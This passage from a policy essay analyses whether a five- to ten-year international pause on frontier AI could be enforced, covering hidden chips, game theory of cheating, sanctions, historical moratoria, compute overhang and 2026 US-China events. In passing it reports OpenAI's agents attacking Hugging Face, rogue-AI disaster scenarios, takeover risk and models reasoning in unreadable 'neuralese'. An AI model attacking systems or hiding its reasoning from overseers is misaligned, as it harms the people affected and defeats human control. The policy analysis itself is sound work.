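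In Gan's example, after about month 19, monitoring strict enough to deter a violation costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 32. The figures are illustrative, but both dates fall well short of the five-year stop in Plan A. A stop that long would need cheaper monitoring or faster responses than the example assumes.

Stopping production of chips that can train AI would remove much of this pressure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* argues that such a stop might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research. That now looks optimistic, because many of the chips that an early stop would have prevented probably exist already. When the paper appeared in July 2025, forecasters expected AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years. If efficiency tripled each year, the existing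 chips could do the work of 243 times as many after five years.

Chips also wear out, but there is little public evidence on how long AI chips last under constant use. If a tenth of the remaining hidden chips failed each year, about 590 of the original 1,000 would still work after five years and 350 after ten. If methods improved 1.3-fold a year, training after ten years would then take more than 8 years instead of 3. If they improved threefold a year, it would take 17 hours instead of 6. Chip failures would therefore help a pause a great deal if research were slow but hardly at all if it were fast. A violator could also avoid much of the wear by leaving the chips switched off until better methods were available.

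In its plan for a hardwired pause, Mint proposes that governments retire the chips they know about without waiting for them to fail. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the inference-only replacements would take one to four years to develop, so a one-year pause would probably end before they were ready. A ten-year pause could rely on them for most of its length. This makes a long pause easier to keep in one respect, because nobody has to monitor a chip that inspectors have seen destroyed.

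A state that could no longer buy chips capable of training AI might try to make its own. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copying the whole supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. The chips also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and no other company can do this at the scale and yield of Taiwan's TSMC.

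China is probably the country best placed to try. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says it has come closest to making every part of the chip supply chain at home but is still not very close. He also says that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. These are remarks in an interview, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's count, which attributes only about 5% of the world's frontier chips to China. But China began this effort years ago, under pressure from American export controls, so part of the decade it needs would already have passed when a pause began.

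A violator might not need the best chips. If home-made chips were a fifth as fast as foreign ones, five times as many could do the same work, and if efficiency tripled each year, it would make up the difference in about 18 months. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think it would help to track chipmaking equipment as well as chips once smaller clusters become dangerous. Inspectors would also have to visit factories that make inference-only chips, since some of the same machines could make chips capable of training.

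### What each length would require

Governments could enforce a one-year pause with fairly crude rules, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal to make companies use all their computing power for inference. That rule would also stop safety experiments, but only for a year.

A five-year pause would require a much better count of chips and some restraint on research. A ten-year pause would also require governments to replace most of the hardware and keep AI systems from doing the research that people had stopped doing. The table applies to a pause meant to prevent new frontier models, and the 1,000 hidden chips in its second row are only an illustration.

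| | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Can stay fixed | Needs lowering as methods improve | Needs repeated lowering, along with the number of chips people may keep unmonitored |
| Yearly efficiency gain at which a hidden run would finish just as the pause ends | About 700 times | About 2.5 times | About 1.45 times |
| Research on methods | Can mostly continue | Must grow more slowly than before | Must stop growing, and probably shrink |
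| AI systems that can do research | Companies stop using them to improve frontier models | Inspectors also look for secret use on small clusters | The same checks last a decade, and nobody can recall models that are already public |
| Existing training-capable chips | Owners use them for inference under monitoring | Governments find nearly all of them and start to replace them | Governments retire nearly all of them, except at monitored research sites |
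| New chips | Governments track shipments | Factories switch to inference-only chips or send every chip to a monitored site | Inspectors also track chipmaking equipment and watch for independent supply chains |

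## Would governments agree to a pause, and what would hold them to it?

A pause between the United States and China would last only while each government expected to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it, because no court could make either of them keep it for ten years. Inspections and sanctions can change that calculation, and so can the leaders' beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

### The temptation to cheat

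Gan works through the choice with illustrative values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the world that follows is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless only one of them develops more capable AI. A catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing, has a 10% chance if both pause, 20% if one continues secretly and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's result, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The table gives one country's result in each case.

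| | Rival pauses | Rival develops AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country develops AI | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country gets more by developing AI, whatever its rival does. But if both develop it, each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two governments chose only once, and neither could see what the other was doing, both would develop AI.

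Governments may behave differently if they face the same choice every year. Suppose the values in the table are yearly, and that both countries race permanently once inspectors catch a violation. Compared with keeping the agreement, a violator gains 0.7 a year until inspectors catch it and loses 1.5 a year afterwards. Let d be the value a government places on next year relative to this one, and q the yearly chance of detection. A government does no better by cheating if q is at least (1 − d)/d × 0.7/1.5. The next table gives the lowest q that meets this condition. In its last column, successful cheating is worth 8 instead of 3.2.

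| Value of next year relative to this year | Detection needed if cheating is worth 3.2 | Detection needed if cheating is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% a year | 19% a year |
| 90% | 5% a year | 41% a year |
| 80% | 12% a year | 92% a year |
| 50% | 47% a year | Even certain detection is not enough |

Light inspection is enough to keep patient governments to a pause if they expect to gain little from cheating, but if they expect to gain a great deal, inspectors must catch almost every violation, even when the governments are fairly patient.

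This calculation assumes that a government that cheats always has future cooperation to lose. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent superiority would not care much about that loss. Gan therefore treats cheating as a single gamble, in which the rival either discovers the violation in time and resumes development, or doesn't. With the values in the first table, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a rational government from cheating. If success is worth 8, the chance must be 79%. At 32%, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a nervous rival would probably insist on a much higher chance of discovery.

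Fear of AI makes cheating less attractive. In Gan's example, a country that cheats alone accepts a 20% risk of catastrophe. If its leaders put that risk above 34%, cheating would be worth less than 2.5 to them. They would then keep the agreement without any inspectors, as long as they expected the rival to keep it too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe and if the first country to leave gains little in the race.

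But a very high risk also weakens the threat to resume development. At a 40% risk, resuming is worth 1.0 to the country that discovers the violation, compared with 0.6 for waiting, so the threat is believable. At 80%, resuming would be worth −0.2, so a violator could expect its rival to keep waiting. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until about month 10. Governments that are very afraid of AI would need another way to punish a violator.

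### Is patience enough?

The economist Barry Eichengreen and his coauthors Fithian and Holliday, who all helped write the hardwired pause proposal, are more optimistic. Their article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, rejects the view that fear of falling behind would soon end any pause. The English version in Mint argues that the United States and China would be playing a repeated game under monitoring, in which a violator's future losses could outweigh its immediate gains. It cites the history of nuclear weapons as a reason to try.

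They concede that large potential gains could tempt states to cheat, and that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. They also warn that US and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that a pause might fail without a complete enough count of existing chips.

The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. A country that secretly built superintelligence might not face the devastating retaliation it could still expect if it had secretly built a few extra warheads. But a violator would first have to train a model better than Astra, and one such model would probably not give it superintelligence. The repeated-game argument is therefore strongest early in a pause, when a violator gains the least from a single violation and needs the most chips to carry it out.

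Any ten-year pause would span at least two US presidential elections, which would make it harder to sustain. If each election had a 20% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the agreement would have a 64% chance of surviving two elections and a 51% chance of surviving three. The 20% figure is invented, but a pause that depended on one president's support would be fragile. *AI breakout time* blames the collapse of the Iran nuclear deal mainly on political pressures, not on its technical design.

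Cooperation would also end sooner if governments were slow to respond to violations. The limit of about 19 months in Gan's example assumes that they respond at once. If they take a month, cooperation lasts until month 15, and if they take two, until month 11. Cooperation would last longer, until about month 25, if the follower matched the leader's safety research and inspectors could confirm it, because both countries would have more to lose by ending it.

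The example also assumes that one country is six months behind and has fewer chips. The lag is realistic, since ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones. But if the follower had as many chips as the leader, the agreement in Gan's example could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

Some critics in Washington doubt that China would comply. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives an account that is hard to reconcile with theirs, in which China is sceptical of arms control and would regard any limit on its AI as arms control.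 But Dodge and Hochberg identify a real imbalance, since journalists and courts are more likely to expose a violation in the United States than in China. Washington would therefore need stronger inspections than Beijing would.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that the US and Chinese governments talk but avoid binding commitments and verifiable targets. It compares this with the Cold War hotline, which was useful in crises but did not limit weapons. Such talks could reduce misunderstandings, but they would not make cheating on a pause less tempting.

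### Penalties at home and abroad

Each government would first have to control its own companies. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company expects to gain. If a secret model would bring in $50 billion and the chance of being caught was 50%, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion. That is more than the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in November in the largest IPO in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

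Governments would therefore need penalties other than fines. Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before a large training run, and a regulator could withdraw it without first proving in court that the company had done harm. The regulator could also cut off a violator's access to chips, and prosecutors could charge its executives.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants authorities to be able to block the training, internal use and release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also wants companies to remain liable for damage caused by carelessness, even if they followed the rules. These powers would let a government enforce a pause at home, although Amodei proposes them to slow the AI race rather than pause it.

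Abroad, the most obvious penalty for a violator is to stop selling it the equipment it needs. A single advanced machine for printing chips takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, according to Mint, so it would be very hard to smuggle. Koopmanschap and Barten think that in the worst case governments could halt all production of new AI chips, because only a few factories and suppliers would have to stop.

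Such an embargo works slowly, because the violator keeps the chips it already has. If those were enough to finish a frontier training run in five months, the embargo would come too late. It would be more effective against a country that had only a few thousand chips or was trying to expand its stock over several years. China could also retaliate, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking depends on.

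MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would threaten sanctions but also offer countries that joined rewards, which might include security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. MIRI expects its American-Chinese coalition to persuade nearly every other country, or to "sufficiently suppress" AI development elsewhere. This is plausible for a country that imports all its chips. But sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and no coalition could apply comparable pressure to the United States or China if either broke the agreement.

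### Force and the danger of escalation

If sanctions failed, stopping a project would mean sabotaging or attacking it. Advocates of a pause disagree about how openly to discuss this. The podcaster Liron Shapira asked Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the research company Gladstone AI, whether the United States should have bombs ready in case data centres go rogue. Jeremie Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said", and contrasted this with the approach of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for a global shutdown in 2023.

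A threat of force could deter a small country that doubted it could hide its data centres. But attacking a nuclear power's data centre could start a war worse than the violation. The attack might also fail, because attackers can't hit chips they haven't found, and the violator could have copied the model elsewhere. Governments that feared an attack would have a reason to put their computers underground, where they would be harder for inspectors to count.

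Sabotaging a data centre through its software would be less visible than bombing it, but the violator might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault and not be deterred. If it did recognise the sabotage, it might think a larger attack had begun.

False alarms make force especially dangerous, and when violations are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance each year that a rival runs a secret project, and that an intelligence agency would detect a real project 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of its alarms would be genuine. If governments waited for confirmation from a second source that was equally reliable and made unrelated mistakes, about 87% of the confirmed alarms would be genuine.

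A government could respond in steps. It might ask for an explanation, demand an immediate inspection, restrict chip sales and then resume its own development, leaving force until last. A refusal to admit inspectors would itself be evidence. But each step takes time, and in Gan's example two months of delay take about eight months off the life of the agreement. A pause that leaves a long breakout time is therefore safer in this respect too, because governments can check an alarm before acting on it. (Any body with powers like these could also abuse them.)

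### How earlier pauses held or failed

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, though they had signed no treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. None of the three resumed until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. To carry out so many tests so quickly, it must have prepared during the moratorium.

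The negotiators disagreed mainly about underground nuclear tests, which were hard to distinguish from small earthquakes. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept very few. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering the other's territory. It is still in force, but underground testing continued for decades. France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

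A similar agreement on AI would ban runs the size of Astra's, which are hard to hide, and allow small experiments. It would probably be easier to keep than MIRI's rules. But better methods would gradually make frontier training easier to hide, which never happened with underground tests.

Biologists managed a shorter pause without inspectors. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they complied. The pause ended about seven months later at the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for most of the experiments and continued to rule out the most dangerous. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, companies were not yet making money from it, and everyone knew when the conference would take place. Few organisations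 can build frontier AI either, but companies already make money from it and no comparable conference has been scheduled.

The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer, from October 2014 to December 2017. The government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, and ended the pause when it introduced a review process for such work. The pause held because the government paid for most of the research, but it did not bind laboratories abroad or those with private money. The government could not stop frontier AI training by withholding funding, because the leading companies pay for it from sales and investment.

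These cases suggest that an informal pause can last for months or a few years while participants have little to gain by leaving. A pause of five to ten years in a field worth trillions of dollars would be new. The 1963 treaty is the best precedent for a lasting agreement, but it lasted partly because it let both countries continue most of what they wanted to do.

### Where companies and governments stood in December 2026

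AI companies paused several times in 2026, each time briefly. OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the company then released Astra even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's plans and Amodei's proposals for new laws. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its parameters better and improve alignment. Mynavi News reports that it has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is transferring more than 100 others. Smaller experiments continue, and the company says it will extend the delay if its safeguards are not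 good enough by January.

Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month. The piece accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing new models during the delay, so it has given up little so far.

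The company is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build a better one. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If a company needed six months for each generation of models and could do nothing useful towards the next one during a 75-day wait, it would produce about seven generations in five years instead of ten. In practice it could keep working with older models, so the rule would slow self-improvement by less than this and would not stop it.

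Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause in June, but Amodei now writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build AI safely and democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that even the best current standards are far too low. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

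His first essay, in September, had proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together.
3. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic has begun the first step. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September, supports similar measures across the industry, but it is not legally binding. A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. These limits would cap how capable AI becomes, but could still allow a fast takeoff up to that cap.

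In July, AI company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which went beyond these voluntary steps. According to the Institute for Progress, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI R&D. That would be useful preparation for a pause but falls short of one.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

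Trump also said that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. When asked what this meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither leader is reported to have said anything that would limit training.

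At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. Nautilus reports that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In the same article, Wesley Holliday says political willingness may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, though he thinks it could change within months if AI caused enough disruption.

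American voters are more worried than their president. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though they would not all necessarily support a ten-year halt, especially if it hurt the economy or their pensions. Some members of Congress do want a halt. After Meta's chief AI officer warned in November about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA.

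### An agreement after a disaster

The Harris brothers interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China would not sign a treaty unless something changed. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because ratifying it would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it just as easily, which is a serious weakness in a pause meant to last ten years.

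The brothers think a disaster could change this quickly. They expect a rogue AI to cause deaths at some point, and give the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. In their scenario, Trump would then meet Xi and demand that China stop. The United States would have to stop too for the deal to last. They call such an event an "AI Chernobyl" and want the US government to have its enforcement tools ready beforehand.

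There is some historical support for this. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the 1963 test ban and the Moscow-Washington hotline came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and says earlier nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance. That is too dismissive of the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium, but the crisis clearly made both leaders more willing to sign. The Council also argues that China, which was not a party to the crisis, never learned the same lesson. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* likewise attributes many past agreements on new technology to shocks, and credits Anthropic's Mythos model with helping to bring AI safety back onto the U.S.-China agenda.

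But a shock does not always lead to restraint. The attack on Hugging Face in July was followed by talks, a voluntary accord and calls for a slowdown, but no limit on training. A much deadlier incident could also divide the two countries, particularly if one country's AI killed the other's citizens. If nobody could quickly establish where the AI came from, either government might take the incident for a deliberate attack.

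The 1963 agreement also relied heavily on earlier work. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, but governments had already spent five years arguing about which explosions they could detect. Jeremie Harris says the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped training. If the disaster came this winter, Trump and Xi could order their companies to stop training within days, but neither could be sure the other's companies had obeyed unless each country let the other's inspectors into its data centres or switched the chips off.

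## Does a pause remove risk or shift it?

A pause that governments agreed to hastily after a disaster could also collapse quickly. Some critics think such a collapse would be more dangerous than never pausing, because the chips and methods for a fast takeoff would be ready to use. Others expect a pause to benefit less careful developers, or to give too much power to whoever enforces it.

### Chips and methods that pile up

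Overhang is the computing power and methods that build up during a pause and that developers can use all at once when it ends. The 2023 critic who worried about feedback also objected that a pause would create overhang, and PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes the arithmetic. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a ten-year pause, it would double four times, and the same money would buy 16 times as much at the end.

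Better methods would multiply this gain. Over ten years, algorithmic efficiency would rise 11-fold under the earlier estimate for research that stops growing, or about 59,000-fold if it tripled every year. The table combines each figure with different rules for chips to show how much more a developer with a constant budget could get out of training on the day the pause ended.

| Chips during a ten-year pause | Methods improve 11-fold | Methods improve 59,000-fold |
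|---|---|---|
| Factories keep making better training-capable chips | 176 times | 940,000 times |
| Factories stop making them | 11 times | 59,000 times |
| Factories stop, and a tenth of the old chips fail each year | 4 times | 21,000 times |

Stopping chip production therefore helps a great deal if research has slowed, but not nearly enough if it hasn't. It would also make developers wait for factories to restart before they could expand.

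PauseAI supports pausing hardware improvements that matter for AI. The 2023 critic thought this would be politically much harder than pausing training, because many other industries use the same chips. Inference-only chips are one way to avoid this difficulty, but they still make existing models more capable. A model gives better answers when it has enough compute to try many and check its work, so some of the danger would arrive during the pause.

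Governments could also lift the limits in stages. If they doubled the permitted size of training runs every six months, developers would take two years to use up a 16-fold overhang and nearly four years to use up a 176-fold one. The critic replied that the legal limit would still rise faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if governments want AI to catch up with where it would have been, but they could instead double the limit every 2.5 years, or stop after any step.

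Lifting limits in stages deals well with overhang if a pause ends by agreement, but it doesn't help if the pause collapses, because a developer who breaks the rules won't follow the schedule.

### If the agreement collapses

Plan A would build up an especially large overhang, because the number of chips would keep growing while governments held back algorithmic progress. This is Tom Davidson's main criticism in the essay Forethought published. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with buildings made of tinder.

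The speed of takeoff after a pause depends on how much the extra chips speed up AI research. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power makes takeoff about five times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that his guess was lower, at about three times as fast. The table applies both figures to a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted a year.

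| Computing power when the deal collapses | Length of takeoff, Kokotajlo's guess | Length, Davidson's figure | Davidson's figure if 5% of the year can't be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the 2030 level (2033) | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 4 days | 14 hours | 19 days |

The last column reflects an objection from a reader of the Forethought essay. More chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result, so squeezing a year of progress into a day would mean avoiding nearly every such wait. The 5% share of unavoidable waiting is invented, but even a small share makes the most extreme figures implausible. A takeoff of 19 days would still be too fast for most governments to respond to.

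Methods would pile up too. A violator could adopt at once all the published algorithms that governments had judged too dangerous to use.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in case a pause deal breaks down. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep running. If the deal broke down, either country could destroy the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly what they had at the start. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and thinks that without it, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway.

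Davidson doubts that the fail-safe would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its best model elsewhere. He worries most that the other government would not punish a violation because it would lose its own data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would deter enforcement instead. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s could make up most of the economy. The destruction would leave China with about a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half.

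As one fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to check for a false alarm. In the earlier example, most alarms from a single source were false.

Davidson's main alternative is to stop adding chips and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would leave far fewer chips that could drive a sudden jump in capability later, but secret projects could get hold of software more easily than chips. It might also push companies towards "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. With more chips, companies could get the same capability from larger models that reason in plain text. Davidson isn't sure which path is safer, but he would start with software because governments can add chips later much more easily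 than they can persuade owners to destroy them. That is a strong reason to start with software if we don't yet know whether the fail-safe would work.

A full shutdown could also collapse. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but doesn't recommend one, because it expects the agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties and the Iran deal. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026, while the Iran deal lasted barely two years. He concludes that governments should finish what they want to do within a decade or two.

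If a shutdown destroyed chips and factories, there would be little left to race with when it collapsed. But one of Plan A's authors pointed out in the online discussion that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then matter more, because it would be insignificant beside Plan A's enormous legal data centres but perhaps decisive in a world with almost none. Such a shutdown is therefore safer than Plan A if the agreement breaks openly, but more exposed to a secret project if it doesn't.

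Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, prefers the shutdown for another reason. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers and press on. Still, he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI down.

### Work that moves elsewhere

The 2023 critic also expected a pause in some countries to push research into others. Illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. The governments of those countries would invest heavily to get ahead.

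This objection is hard to answer if only one country pauses. Suppose the United States stopped for two years with a six-month lead over China. At their present pace, Chinese companies would finish 18 months ahead of the paused frontier. At half that pace they would finish six months ahead, and at a quarter they would draw level. Kokotajlo expects Chinese companies to slow down without American advances to build on, but nobody knows whether they would slow by three quarters.

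PauseAI agrees that a national pause might fail and wants a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It also claims that non-state groups could not secretly gather the resources to train human-level AI until at least a decade after the largest companies could. That is optimistic if training methods improve quickly. In the earlier example, 1,000 hidden chips could finish a frontier training run in 4.4 years if efficiency tripled each year.

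Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, offers some evidence that restrictions move work around. Within a year of tighter American chip controls, according to his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, China's SMIC was making an advanced chip for a Huawei phone, of the kind the controls were meant to block. A determined state can find substitutes, but supplying a frontier data centre is much harder than making a phone chip, and China still has only about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. China also never agreed to the limits, so the case is better evidence about export controls than about a coordinated pause.

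Even if every country joined a pause, the leading companies would lose their advantage as others caught up to the permitted level. PauseAI notes that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the companies catching up might care less about it. PauseAI accepts this as a fair objection to a pause of fixed length, but not to its own proposal, which would let nobody resume until AI was provably safe. That reply holds only if every company must pass the same test. Losing the current leaders' advantage may also matter less for safety than it seems, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

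Kokotajlo wants others to catch up. He argues that if all the frontier companies are in one country, its government could nationalise them and one person could control all the most powerful AI. Davidson sees catching up as a danger because more projects would be able to start a takeoff. To illustrate, suppose each capable project has a 2% chance each year of breaking the rules. The chance that at least one does so over ten years is 45% with three projects and 87% with ten.

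The two men are worried about different disasters, and the right number of projects depends on how well inspectors can monitor them. Davidson adds that Plan A would strengthen China in any race that followed a collapse, and he thinks such a race could end in a single global dictatorship. But he considers this far from decisive, since he expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of dictatorship.

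### Power over everyone else

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who works at MIRI) gave the fullest account of the fear of an over-powerful enforcer in his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He cites a common estimate of the human brain's computing power, which suggests that developers could eventually train human-level AI with only about 10^24 FLOP. That much computing cost around $1 million at the time, and MIRI later chose the same number as its limit. Chips and methods keep improving, so even if a ban made computing about ten times as expensive, the old price might return within a decade.

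Enforcers would then have to watch ordinary people and suppress the exchange of ideas. Barnett argues that governments can't even eliminate tax havens, and that a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He would accept one to prevent a clearly imminent catastrophe, but didn't think the evidence of one was strong enough.

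The sceptic in the 2025 exchange also feared that a pause would make the world less free and less dynamic. The supporter disagreed, arguing that in a fast takeoff most people would have no time to notice what was happening, let alone resist it, so a small group could seize power with AI's help. A slowdown would leave time for checks, and an agreement might require more countries and people to have a say. The supporter thought this benefit was much larger than the harm from enforcing a one- or two-year pause. Kokotajlo similarly argues that if a president controlled an American AI programme without transparency, the Supreme Court and Congress would not know what its AI systems were doing.

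The supporter's reply is convincing for a short pause that inspectors can enforce at large data centres. The 2023 estimate counted at most about 1,300 sites above 10 megawatts, and inspecting them would not require searching homes. Barnett's objection becomes stronger as dangerous training runs need less computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, a ten-year pause could reach the point he feared well before "a few decades" had passed, though it might not if research nearly stopped.

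What inspectors can see matters as much as how many places they visit. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it would let governments read almost everything people do with AI, at a time when people would use AI for business, engineering and politics. The plan includes guarantees that some companies won't store what users write, but full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker, partial guarantee would cover up to another 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have neither. If all these limits were reached, about 0.1% of the computing power would carry any such guarantee.

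Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' requests would be no more exposed than they are today. One of the plan's authors replied to the critic that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without its ban on new advanced open models. That suggests the surveillance is optional. Another participant answered that governments able to carry out the private version would always have a reason to switch to the less private one, and the plan has no penalty for doing so.

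### Misuse and conflict during the pause

People could keep misusing existing models during a pause. If the pause came near human level, those models would be very capable, and Alexander notes that the technology behind a cancer cure could also help someone make a biological weapon. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would confine the riskiest AI-driven industry to monitored zones.

Misuse would happen without a pause too, so the extra danger of a pause comes from delaying AI that could defend against misuse or prevent other disasters such as nuclear war. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of takeover by 15 percentage points but adds ten years of exposure. The yearly chance of an equally bad disaster would have to be about 1.6% to cancel the benefit, even if superintelligence would have removed that danger completely. Few people put the chance that high for today's models, but the figure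 might be reasonable for human-level models that anyone can download.

Plan A's fail-safe would add a danger, because a government could use it for reasons unrelated to AI. The same critic imagines China deciding that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and destroying both countries' data centres to gain an advantage. China might also fear an unstable American president. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but governments would have to rely on experts, who may disagree, to tell whether an AI takeoff has begun. Each country might therefore suspect the other's motives even when the alarm was genuine. Kokotajlo argues in the plan's defence that losing data centres would at least be less likely to cause a world war than a missile attack.

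### A pause that nobody ends

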